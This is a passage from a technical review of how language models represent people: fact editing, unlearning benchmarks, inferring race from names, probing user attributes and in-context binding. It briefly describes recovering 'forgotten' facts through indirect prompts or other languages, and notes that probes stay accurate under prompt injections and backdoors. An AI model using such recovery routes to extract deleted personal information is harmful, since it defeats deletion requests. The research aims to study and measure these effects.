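A more serious objection is that the edit may not change the stored club at all. ROME searches for a vector that makes the model output "Inter Miami", and that vector can outweigh "Paris Saint-Germain" without removing it from the other layers. Some evidence for this comes from unlearning, a related technique that trains a model to stop producing certain information. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations before and after unlearning and found that they stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only near the output. This result may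 not carry over, because high similarity could hide a small but important change and ROME edits earlier layers. But if the old club does survive an edit, the model could still derive Messi's residence from it. An unchanged answer would then suggest that the two facts are connected, the opposite of the argument's conclusion.

The other objection is about where facts are stored. Researchers choose which layer to edit partly by causal tracing, the restoration experiment that pointed to the middle MLPs, so a successful edit seems to confirm that the fact was stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J had learned. For each fact, they compared how strong the tracing effect was at a layer with how well a ROME edit worked at the same layer. If edits work by changing the stored fact, they should work best at the layers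 where the tracing effect is strongest.

They found no such relationship. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but ROME could still change facts by editing layers 4 to 9. This is probably because a strong enough addition to the residual stream in one layer can override information from another.

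Hase and colleagues found a connection between causal tracing and editing success when they changed the editing task to resemble tracing more closely, but even then the choice of layer predicted how well an edit worked far better than the tracing result did. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* describes another case, in which edits at one location had exactly the effects researchers would expect if the behaviour were located there, even though it was not.

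The objection weakens the argument but does not reverse it. If an edit can succeed somewhere other than where the fact is stored, related answers may fail to change because of how ROME writes facts rather than how training does. Adding a vector at Messi's name may likewise corrupt the model's answer about his mother's name, even if training kept the two facts well apart.

A better test would use invented people, such as those in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, where each person's employer determines the city where they work. Researchers could leave the city out of half of the biographies, so that a model would have to derive it from the employer for those people, and then edit everyone's employer in the model. If the city changed only for people whose biographies had left it out, the unchanged answers would come from separately stored facts. If the city changed for neither group, the problem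 would be the editing method.

### Removing a whole person

Sometimes engineers want to delete all of a model's information about a person, for instance because that person has asked them to. This is a much larger change than editing one fact, and it directly tests whether engineers can remove information about one person without damaging the rest.

The TOFU benchmark uses invented authors. Researchers train a model on facts about them, then try to make it forget some of the authors. They can compare the result with a model that never learned about those authors. The RWKU benchmark uses famous people whom models have already learned about from ordinary text. This is closer to a real deletion request, but nobody has a copy of the model trained without the person, so researchers have to judge the deletion by its effects.

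*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes tests of whether a model has forgotten one person, the novelist Stephen King. Some questions ask for facts about him directly. Others are indirect, such as asking in Spanish where he was born, or first establishing that *Carrie* is the novel about a telekinetic schoolgirl and then asking who wrote it. A neighbour set covers facts that the model should keep, such as the plots of his books and the actors in their adaptations. Further tests check the model's general abilities and whether it still predicts text about King better than it should.

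It is hard to separate what should be forgotten from what should be kept, because facts about a person are also facts about other things. A model made to forget Stephen King should still describe *Carrie* as a novel about a telekinetic girl, but should no longer be able to identify who wrote it. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka et al., 2025) gives the example of Benedetto Varchi, who was born in Florence. Removing his birthplace may affect what the model can recall about Florence, so facts about the city make one kind of neighbour set. Another kind consists of questions with similar wording. The paper cites earlier work that found the most damage in questions of this second kind. If so, a test restricted to related people and places could miss much of the damage.

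*PRMU* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of damage to a model's knowledge of related people, covering 1,080 public figures. The models tested also process images, but many of the questions use text alone. For each person, Chen and colleagues chose the five highest-scoring other people as neighbours. The score adds shared occupation, shared nationality and similarity of appearance, then subtracts the differences in birth year and popularity. Each term lies between 0 and 1. Someone with the same job and nationality, a visual similarity of 0.6 and differences of 0.1 and 0.2 would score 1 + 1 + 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 2.3.

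An unlearning method in this test receives only the person's name and a photograph, since the original training text is rarely available. The model itself therefore generates a biography, a list of facts, and questions and answers about the person for the method to use. The more aggressively existing methods removed someone, the more they often damaged the model's information about the neighbours, and prompts that combined text and images could still bring the target's facts back.

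That damage is what we would expect if the model represents a person partly through features shared with similar people, but it does not prove this, because more precise methods might cause less damage. *GONE* (2026) reports less damage for its own method on Llama 3, with a score of 0.882 out of 1 for keeping other knowledge intact. The method trains the model to retain facts about the target's neighbours. When the researchers replaced 80 percent of those neighbours with random, distant entities, the score barely changed (0.894). Either training on almost any entities protects other knowledge about as well, or the score is not sensitive to damage close to the target.

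Like edits, deletions can suppress an answer and leave the knowledge in place. *GONE* tests for this with paraphrases, reversed questions and questions that need several steps. One method it compared appeared to forget almost perfectly, but largely because it refused to answer in 71.5 percent of cases. The paper's own method never refused, and the paper concludes that it removed the knowledge rather than hiding it. That conclusion is too strong, because a model can give wrong answers about a person while its activations still encode the right ones. Chen and colleagues more cautiously say that their own scores mainly measure suppression.

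A model can also recover an apparently forgotten fact through its connections to other facts. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) calls this knowledge entanglement, and describes how persuasive prompts can bring the fact back by reactivating related knowledge. A user who cannot get King's name by asking who wrote *Carrie* might get it by asking about the film's credits.

A fact removed in English can also remain accessible in other languages. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) removed a simple fact from a small Llama model and measured how far the effect spread. The removal disrupted distant facts by around 8 percent. It carried over at about 50 percent to languages in which the words resembled the English ones, but only weakly to Russian and Portuguese, so the paper concludes that a developer would have to repeat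 the unlearning in those languages. The fact did not concern a person. Names often look alike across languages that share an alphabet, which might help a deletion spread, but not to Russian, which would write Stephen King's name in different letters.

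## What a model assumes about a person it does not know

A model that has learned nothing about a person can still produce an answer about them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a sentence about the unfamiliar Michael Batkin with "pickleball". For such a person, a model has only its general knowledge of people. It can assume that the person has a father and an occupation, use typical values for these attributes, or infer something from a name, job or writing style.

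*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each kind of guess. A model may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because "London" often follows "was born in", whoever the sentence is about. It may predict that Kye Ji-Su is a citizen of South Korea because the name looks Korean.

### Answers about invented people

The simplest way to isolate this knowledge is to ask about people who don't exist. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about 15 relations, with 200 invented subjects for each. Seven relations concern ordinary people: father, mother, occupation, university, instrument, sport and playing position. The others concern companies, landmarks, products, stars and superheroes. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible matches for only five of the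 3,000 subjects, all superheroes. Some of the names, such as Emily Brown, must belong to many real people, but nothing in the question identifies a particular one.

The researchers put the questions to four chat models with seven to eight billion weights and counted any specific answer as invented. Gemma declined to name Emily Brown's father. In a separate test, a larger Mistral model described someone called Busu Bobaka as a YouTuber.

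They suspected that models invent answers more readily for relations that a linear map captures well, as Hernandez and colleagues had found for an athlete's sport. Lu and colleagues fitted a map for each relation on real examples and then tested it on real examples they had held back:

Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

Here s is the subject's vector, o is the vector of the right answer, and ô is the map's prediction. If the cosine with the answer is 0.1 for the subject and 0.8 for the prediction, Δcos is 0.7. In the paper's examples, the relation between a landmark and its country scores 0.94, and that between a person and their father scores 0.69.

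Across the 15 relations, the models invented answers more often for more linear relations. The correlation was between 0.58 and 0.84, depending on the model.

The proposed mechanism is that a linear map gives an answer even for a person the model does not know. The map turns an invented athlete's vector into one that lies among the vectors for sports, and the model then names a sport. When a relation is less linear, the model has no such map to use, so it is more likely to decline to answer.

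Lu and colleagues state that their results are not direct evidence for this mechanism. They fitted the maps to real subjects and never checked whether a map, applied to an invented person, gives the answer that the model invents. Linear relations also tend to have fewer common answers, which in itself makes them easier to guess. Linearity still predicted invented answers after they controlled for most measures of this, but not after they controlled only for the effective number of answers. Only seven relations were about ordinary people, so the result may reflect relations in general more than how models treat strangers.

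How often a model guesses also depends on its instructions. In the main experiment, the models were told to answer "with a single short phrase", which may have discouraged them from declining. When told to answer only if they knew, most models invented almost nothing. So a model that declines to answer may still have the generic answer available.

Lu and colleagues also examined 13,960 wrong answers about real subjects, and 80.9 percent were at least the right type of thing, such as a country when the question asked for one. Such answers were more common for relations that a linear map captures well. But the researchers used a strict standard. When one model named Yehudi Menuhin's father as Salomon Menuhin, they counted the answer as implausible because no publicly known person has that name. Yet the answer combines a man's first name with the son's surname, which is what generic knowledge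 about families would supply. A model can therefore make an educated guess even when a linear map captures the relation poorly.

### What a name gives away

Researchers can score inferences from names more easily when they know the truth about many people who are not famous. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, used voter files from Florida and North Carolina, where voters report their own race when they register. He took 10,000 voters from each state, split equally among four racial categories, and gave language models each voter's full name and county.

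Guessing a voter's race at random would be right 25 percent of the time. Gemini 3.0 Flash was right for 83.8 percent of voters in Florida and 83.5 percent in North Carolina. The standard statistical method, which combines census tables of names with the racial make-up of an area, was right for about 78 percent in both states. Removing the county lowered Gemini's accuracy by only about one percentage point, while also removing the first and middle names lowered it to about 69 percent. Most of the information therefore came from the name, and much of that came from the combination of first name and surname.

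How much a name reveals about a person depends on local naming customs. In Lebanon, where the voter file records religious sect, Gemini correctly classified 97.2 percent of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34.2 percent of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other sects. When names were ambiguous, models tended to choose the largest group. In an extreme case, this default overrode the evidence in the names. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned at length before answering, it labelled 91 percent of a balanced American sample as White, and its accuracy fell from 73 to 33 percent.

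The models could have memorised the voters' records, since North Carolina publishes its file online. Dasanaike tested this by shuffling first names and surnames among voters of the same race, which produced full names that appeared in neither file. If Gemini had been recalling individuals, its accuracy should have dropped, but it rose slightly, from 82.0 to 84.5 percent in North Carolina and from 83.2 to 84.2 percent in Florida.

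He also compared voters who first registered in 2025, after the model's training data ended, with voters who had registered by 2010. Accuracy was 81.8 percent for the first group and 84.5 percent for the second, a difference that could easily be chance with 400 people in each group. This is a weaker control than the shuffled names, because someone who registered recently may have appeared elsewhere on the internet for years.

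In the same paper, Gemini distinguished members of two legally recognised groups in India, the Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes, with 99.2 percent accuracy from names alone. This result might involve knowledge of the individuals, because all 131 people had won seats reserved for one group or the other in 2024, and Gemini may well have been trained on text about them. Shuffling their names would show how much of the accuracy comes from recognising the individuals.

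### Guesses about the user

A chatbot's user is usually a stranger too and often gives no name, so the model has only what the user writes to go on. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues looked for signs that the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 Chat model represents its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

The researchers had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user played a given role, such as an older adult. After each conversation, they added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is", or the same sentence with another attribute in place of age, and trained linear probes on the activations at its last token. For steering, they trained a second set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's last message.

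To test whether these directions affect the model's replies, the researchers steered it towards opposite descriptions of the user and asked GPT-4 to match each reply to a description. With the steering probes and 30 questions per attribute, GPT-4 chose the intended description 93 to 100 percent of the time. When a user asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they steered it towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

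The researchers built a dashboard that shows these estimates beside the chat and lets the user change them. Nineteen people tried it, most with a background in science or technology. They appreciated seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased replies and gave them a greater sense of control.

The probes' high accuracy is less informative than it looks. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on the same conversations without a language model, using only short sequences of words and letters. The table compares the accuracy of this classifier and the original probes.

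| Attribute | Text alone | Probe after the added sentence | Probe for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The role-play instructions were to write conversations that reflected the attribute, so the wording revealed it by design. Some of the cues may also have been patterns typical of the model that generated the text. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones by Llama 2 Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. He concludes that the probe results can neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. The steering results are better evidence because they show that the model can adapt its replies to a description of the user, but they don't show that it forms this description in ordinary use.

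Later studies moved away from role-play in which the user states the attribute. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained similar probes on users' introductions and examined the effect of stereotyped cues, such as a preference for beer suggesting that the user is a man. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used two collections of real conversations whose participants had described themselves. For nearly every attribute, its probes on Gemma and Llama models beat simple baselines in some later layers, but they still performed poorly, evidently because real users reveal much less about themselves than invented ones do.

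When a model has so little information about a person, it assumes typical values. The same study found that another model, Kimi, often predicted that the user was a white man between 18 and 34, a native English speaker, never married and not religious. It never predicted that anyone was 55 or older. The groups it often predicted were also the majority in the data, so a model that always guessed them would often be right without learning anything about the user.

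### Telling a guess from knowledge

Tests of what a model has learned about named people have the same problem, because a name can suggest the answer, as Angela Merkel's German-looking name does. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned this fact about the author of *Pippi Longstocking*, or it may be guessing from her name. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) gives the example of Enrico Fermi, whose Italian name makes Rome a reasonable guess for his birthplace. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) lists facts that were absent from the training text but easy to predict from names, such as Giovanni Lista's Italian citizenship.

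Some of the evidence on how models recall facts probably comes from guesses like these. Saynova and colleagues examined the 1,209 statements that researchers had used for causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, all of which the model completed correctly. They judged that the model probably relied on such shortcuts for 510 of them, and that 365 had subjects too obscure for it to have memorised the answer.

They then built separate sets of prompts for guesses and recall. For guesses, they used invented names and kept answers that the model gave consistently across several wordings. For recall, they kept correct, consistent answers about well-known subjects where they could find no helpful cue in the name or the question. Recall depended on middle-layer MLPs at the name, as earlier studies had reported, while guesses depended more on late MLPs at the end of the prompt. This suggests that individual and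 generic knowledge enter the computation partly in different places. Some of the difference is unsurprising, though, because a guess based only on the wording of a question should not depend on the name.

For a single person, a researcher can compare the real name with recombined ones, as Dasanaike did for voters. The controls for Astrid Lindgren would pair "Astrid" with other Swedish surnames and "Lindgren" with other Swedish first names. Their average result is what the name's parts can explain. Garg's method for probes gives a way to express what remains:

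share = (result for the real name − result for the controls) / (1 − result for the controls)

Here are some invented probabilities for the correct answer:

| Question | Correct answer | Real name | Controls | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindgren's country of birth | Sweden | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Lindgren's town of birth | Vimmerby | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Kazuo Ishiguro's citizenship | British | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.68 |

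The model is most confident about Sweden, but that answer is the weakest evidence that it knows anything about Lindgren. The share of 0.33 is also sensitive to the control average, and would have been 0.17 if the controls had averaged 0.88 instead of 0.85. A question about Vimmerby is better because few Swedes come from there, so a name gives almost no help in guessing it. A question about Ishiguro's citizenship is better still, because he is a British novelist born in Japan and a guess from his name would be wrong.

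A control name spelled almost like a famous one may activate part of the model's information about the famous person, which would make the controls look too good. Using many name combinations and checking that none belongs to someone well known both reduce this risk.

### Learning about people without real ones

These controls remove the individual when researchers test a model. Researchers could also remove real individuals from the training text to see whether a model can acquire generic knowledge without them. Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies taught models that people have birthplaces and employers, but the attributes were random, so a model could not learn from them that Giovanni is probably Italian. A fuller test would train a model on ordinary text with the real people removed.

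Hospitals already produce text of this kind to protect patients' privacy. Redaction replaces a name with a marker, while pseudonymisation replaces it with a realistic substitute. *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* compared two small medical language models, one trained on real records and one on records that a program had pseudonymised. The researchers tested both on five clinical tasks, using real and pseudonymised versions of each task's data. They found no case in which using pseudonymised text throughout made the results worse. They found limited evidence that a model trained on real records sometimes did better when its task data were also real, but any such effect was small.

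Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, trained several models on redacted records and on a version with realistic substitutes. They then trained the models further to find identifying details in medical text, and report significantly better results than earlier systems. This task draws more on generic knowledge about people than most clinical tasks do, because finding a name requires knowledge of what names look like, but it doesn't test what a model would infer from the name.

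Outside medicine, *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data* (2023) used pseudonymised text only for the last stage of training, after the models had learned from ordinary text. Different ways of replacing names gave similar results in judging whether a text was positive or negative. The paper's explanation is that such judgements depend mostly on emotional words and hardly on names. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence of what the models know about people.

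The evidence therefore comes from small models and tasks that barely involve what people are like. Nobody appears to have trained a general-purpose language model on text with every real person replaced, and then tested what it assumes about strangers.

The result of such an experiment would depend on how the researchers chose the substitute names. If they replaced Astrid Lindgren with "Kye Ji-Su" and replaced everyone else's name just as randomly, the model could still learn that people have birthplaces, but names would no longer indicate a person's country. Replacing Swedish names with other Swedish names would preserve that link. If Lindgren had the same substitute in every document, the model could learn her whole biography under the new name. A different Swedish name in each document would prevent this, unless the text also mentioned that she wrote *Pippi Longstocking*.

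## How a model links people to facts stated in its prompt

A prompt can supply facts about a person that the model never learned in training. Given "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Where does Bob live?", a language model can answer "Rome", even though Bob's name gives no useful clue. Because the prompt mentions two cities, the model has to keep track of which person lives in which. Psychologists and AI researchers call this the binding problem, and the link between Bob and Rome is a binding. This binding exists only in the model's activations while it processes the prompt, whereas the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball is stored in the weights and is available in any prompt.

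### A shared label

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that a model links a person to an attribute by giving both the same abstract label, which they call a binding ID. In the example, it would work like this:

1. The model assigns label 0 to the first pair and label 1 to the second, whoever and whatever the pairs contain.
2. The vector at "Alice" comes to hold both her name and label 0, and the vector at "Bob" holds his name and label 1.
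3. The vectors at "Paris" and "Rome" likewise hold the city and label 0 or 1.
4. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks for the city with label 1 and finds Rome.

The researchers mostly tested this on a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights. Their prompts placed people in locations such as "the capital city of France", so the model also had to recall the capital's name.

One prediction, factorizability, is that the vectors at each city hold everything the model needs to know about that city. Suppose a second prompt places Carol in Oslo and Dan in Lima. Copying the vectors at "Oslo" over those at "Paris" should make the model place Alice in Oslo and leave Bob in Rome, because Oslo, like Paris, has label 0. Equivalent swaps had the predicted effect. When the researchers replaced the first person as well as the place, the model linked the new person to the new place. When asked about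 the original person, it gave all the candidates roughly equal probabilities.

The other prediction, position independence, is that the model pairs people with cities by their labels, regardless of where the words appear in the prompt. These models account for position separately in each layer's attention, so researchers can change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector itself. If the model paired people and cities by location, swapping the apparent positions of Alice and Bob would make it place Bob in Paris. Such swaps hardly changed the answers. The model gave slightly more probability to places whose apparent position moved later in the prompt, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias unrelated to binding.

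### Swapping Alice and Bob

Feng and Steinhardt also suggest that a model attaches a label by simple addition:

vector at a person = f(person) + b(label)

vector at an attribute = g(attribute) + c(label)

Researchers could not observe the label vectors directly, but they could estimate the difference between the vectors for label 1 and label 0 by averaging over 500 samples, which largely cancels out the differences between particular people and places. In the invented example below, the first number identifies the person or city and the second is the label.

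| Token | Original | Labels swapped on cities | Labels swapped on people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | (7, 0) | (7, 0) | (7, 1) |
| Bob | (8, 1) | (8, 1) | (8, 0) |
| Paris | (3, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Rome | (5, 1) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |

The difference between the labels is (0, 1). Adding it to Paris and subtracting it from Rome gives Paris label 1, so the model should now place Bob in Paris. Swapping the labels on Alice and Bob as well should make the model place Bob in Rome again.

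LLaMA's behavior matched this prediction. It ranked the correct place above the other one in 99 to 100 percent of the original tests, in 0 to 3 percent after a swap on only the people or only the places, and in 97 to 99 percent after both swaps. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. A model that could no longer match people to places would have been right about half the time, so the scores near zero show that a single swap reversed which person was linked to which place.

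The model could also reason from the new pairs. In a harder test, researchers added statements such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" to the question, and a model with 65 billion weights had to infer which colour someone liked from where they lived. Swapping the labels on either the people or the places reduced accuracy from 73–79 percent to 24–28 percent, so the inferred colour usually changed along with the home. When researchers instead edit a fact into a model's weights, the model's answers to questions that depend on that fact often don't change.

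The labels are not specific to people. In prompts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with estimates from the same task or from other tasks. Accuracy was 88 percent with labels from the same task, 80 percent with labels from prompts about people's favourite foods, and 71 percent with labels from prompts about coloured shapes. Without labels it was 30 percent, about what guessing would give. A model therefore seems to distinguish Alice from Bob in much the same way as it distinguishes a green square from a blue circle. On a multiple-choice task, however, another model linked each letter directly to its option without an abstract label.

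### First pair, second pair, third pair

These labels may largely record the order in which the pairs appear. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, gave models lists of seven pairs. Some lists put objects in boxes, and others matched products to their sellers, as in "The bean is sold by Person Alex, the pie is sold by Person John". The researchers collected the vectors at the name or box in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one direction ordered the vectors by their pair's position in the list.

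Dai and colleagues then moved the vector for the first person or box along this direction in equal steps. One step tended to make the model choose the second pair's attribute, two steps the third's, and so on. For Alex, the answer should change from "bean" to "pie" after one step. The steps did not always match the pairs. In one list of boxes, the second and third steps both produced "map", and no step produced the next object, "coat". They explain that each pair occupies a range of values along the direction, so a step can stay within a range or jump over one.

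The direction encodes the order of the pairs, not the number of words before them. When the researchers put filler phrases of different lengths before the list, a vector's place along the direction had almost no correlation with the filler's length. This is compatible with position independence, which means that once the model has labelled Bob as the second person, moving his vector does not make him the first.

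But the direction also encoded order when the text stated no relation between the members of a pair, as when it described an object and a box as "scattered around". The direction therefore seems to be a general index that the model can use for binding, and a high value along it does not show that the model has linked anything. Dai and colleagues examined only the name or box in the question, so their results do not show how the model numbers the pairs when it first reads them.

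### Three ways to find the answer

A positional index works well for short lists and badly in the middle of long ones. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, find that models combine it with two other ways of retrieving an answer. If the second name-city pair in a prompt is Bob and Rome, and the question is "Where does Bob live?", the positional mechanism retrieves the city from the second pair. The lexical mechanism retrieves the city from the pair that contains "Bob". The reflexive mechanism retrieves "Rome" through a pointer to that word itself.

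The reflexive mechanism helps the model answer questions such as "Who lives in Rome?" when the prompt mentions Bob before Rome. The model can attend only to earlier text, so it computes the vector at "Bob" before it reaches "Rome", and that vector can't contain anything that matches the city. But the vector at "Rome" can contain a pointer back to "Bob", which the model can then follow.

In an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers used pairs of prompts like these, which adapt their example to cities:

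| Prompt | Pairs in order | Question about |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Alice–Paris, Bob–Rome, Carol–Oslo, Dan–Lima | Dan |
| Source | Bob–Paris, Alice–Oslo, Carol–Rome, Dan–Lima | Alice |

Researchers copied the vector at the last token of the source prompt into the original prompt, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. If the vector carries a position, the model should answer "Rome", the city in the original prompt's second pair. If it carries the name Alice, the model should answer "Paris", and if it carries a pointer to Oslo, "Oslo".

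The output "Oslo" could also mean that the copied vector already contained the answer. The researchers checked this with source prompts whose answer did not appear in the original prompt. The model did not give that answer, so the vector must have held a pointer to something the original prompt lacked. When they copied the vector one layer later, the model did give the missing answer.

The researchers tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion weights, on two tasks. They tested two of these models on all ten tasks. In lists of 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of the smallest Gemma model's responses. Many other responses came from nearby groups, as if the position signal were only approximate.

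One possible reason is crowding. Feng and Steinhardt found that a model confuses two pairs when their label vectors are close together. If 20 labels lie along one direction, all but the first and last have close neighbours on both sides. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

The other two mechanisms give a sharper signal. Models relied mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its group and on the reflexive mechanism when it came first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a formula for the score of each group i:

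score(i) = w₁ × N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ × [i = l] + w₃ × [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on p's position in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w are fitted to the model's behaviour, and w₂ and w₃ can vary by group.

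On one task with the smallest Gemma model, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that used only the exact position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 scored by giving every group the same probability. A version that used only a blurred position scored between 0.69 and 0.84, so treating position as exact explains part of the gap between 0.44 and 0.95. The researchers averaged many responses before fitting the formula, so the 0.95 does not measure how well the formula predicts any single answer.

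As the researchers added more filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became more blurred. They suggest this may help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long prompts.

The binding-ID account mostly holds for prompts with two or three people, which is what Feng and Steinhardt tested. In those prompts, swapping labels reverses who has which attribute. But the account is wrong that the label alone connects a person to an attribute. The lexical mechanism can find Rome from Bob's name only if the vector at "Rome" carries some information about Bob, so a binding includes information about the particular person as well as a label that could belong to anyone.

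### Reading out who has which attribute

If bound words have something in common, researchers can use it to read the bindings from a model's activations. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", ordinary probes might detect two names and two occupations without showing which person has which job. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) added a step to match them. They identified a set of directions, the binding subspace, in which the vectors for "Greg" and "nurse" are similar but those for "Greg" and "physicist" are not. The probe can then output WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

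The researchers trained these propositional probes on simple, formulaic sentences, but the probes also worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish. The probes can only output relations and attributes from a fixed list, so they could not identify an occupation missing from that list.

The probes also remained accurate in three situations where the model's answers departed from the prompt: prompt injections (text that tries to override the user's instructions), backdoors (hidden triggers trained into the model) and gender bias. Because of gender bias, for example, a model might answer that Laura is the nurse while its activations still link her to "physicist". Generic knowledge about people would then have distorted the answer without erasing the binding. Feng and colleagues suggest that models often represent a prompt correctly but go wrong when they turn that representation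 into an answer.

Bindings may be harder to read when facts change during a prompt. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used probes on the final token of Llama 3.1 70B, with text in which objects move in and out of boxes, and did not find a consistent record of what all the boxes contained. In a story about several people moving house, a model might also have no single up-to-date list of where everyone lives, and might work out one person's address only when a question requires it.

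### Two people called Carol

The lexical mechanism cannot distinguish two people with the same name. Feng and Steinhardt used prompts such as "Carol from Italy likes arts. Carol from Japan likes hunting." When the question included the country, the model always chose the right hobby. Swapping the labels on either the countries or the hobbies reversed every answer, and swapping both restored them.

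The model can therefore keep the facts about the two Carols separate, but it may not represent them as two people. Both sentences contain the same name, so the model can answer the question just by linking Italy to arts and Japan to hunting. A stricter test would add that the Carol who likes hunting has a brother, then ask whether the Carol from Japan has one. To answer, the model would have to recognise that both descriptions refer to the same person. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments do not answer this either, because every name in their prompts was different.

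### A famous person and a false statement

The model has no stored facts about Alice and Bob that could interfere with what the prompt states. But if the prompt is "Michael Jordan plays soccer. Lionel Messi plays basketball. Which sport does Jordan play?", binding would lead the model to answer "soccer", while its stored knowledge would lead it to answer "basketball". Dai and colleagues leave the interaction between binding and stored knowledge to future work.

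The closest evidence comes from GPT-J, where a falsehood repeated in the prompt usually determined the answer. Hernandez and colleagues could often still recover the true fact from the activations using linear maps. In the gender-bias tests, a learned association determined the answer even though the binding from the prompt was still present. The activations can evidently hold both kinds of information at once, and either can determine the answer.

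A label swap could measure how strongly stored facts influence the answer. Swapping the labels on Jordan and Messi would restore the true pairs. If stored facts influence the answer, the model should be more confident after the swap. For two invented athletes, the swap should not change its confidence.

### A cook called Mary Mallon

Stored knowledge about a person may also influence how a model uses other facts in the prompt. In an informal experiment posted on an online forum, a researcher gave Llama 3.1 8B a fictional disease outbreak and asked whether the evidence justified public health action. In some versions, the suspected source was a cook with no symptoms who had tested positive for the typhoid bacterium. The cook closely resembles Mary Mallon, or "Typhoid Mary", the first person identified as a symptomless carrier of typhoid. The researcher compared her name with 33 common names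 and three similar names, such as "Mary Mallan".

Mallon's name made the model more likely to answer "yes", with the largest effect after a positive test and the smallest after a negative one. For typhoid, the effect was larger when the cook had no symptoms, as in the historical case, although symptoms would normally strengthen the suspicion. For cholera, symptoms made the effect larger. Patching traced the effect to the last token of the surname, where models also recall facts about famous subjects.

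This suggests that information about one historical woman can change a model's judgement of a fictional cook. The evidence is limited because the main results cover one model, one historical figure and one scenario, and some of the differences involving symptoms were not statistically significant. The experiment also does not show whether a description alone can make information about Mallon influence the answer. Every name appeared with the same descriptions, so any such influence would have been the same for all the names and would not have shown up in the comparison.

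### Binding without knowing anyone

The models in these experiments had all been trained on text about huge numbers of real people, and their ability to bind names to attributes might depend on that. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) removed this possibility by training small networks from scratch on sequences of the form "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". The actual names and attributes were arbitrary tokens, paired afresh in every sequence, so the networks had no lasting facts about any individual to learn.

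The networks still developed shared labels. Swapping the labels changed the answer to the other attribute every time, both in a standard transformer and in a simpler network without attention, so binding does not require a transformer.

Variety in the training data mattered more. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, swapping the labels changed the answer 23 percent of the time, compared with nearly 100 percent for larger vocabularies. Five tokens allow at most 800 different sequences, few enough for a network to memorise the answers instead of learning to bind.

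A network can therefore learn to distinguish individuals without learning anything lasting about any of them, if it is trained on enough different ones. The two kinds of learning are separable in this sense, but the ability to distinguish individuals is narrower than generic knowledge about people. Binding lets the network connect Bob to Rome without having learned that people live in cities, and in pretrained models the same binding labels also work for coloured shapes.

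Binding also limits what engineers can achieve by deleting what a model has stored about a person. If they removed everything it had stored about Stephen King, the model should still be able to name him as the author of *Carrie* when the prompt contains that fact, just as it can link Bob to Rome.

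## From a face in a picture to facts about the person

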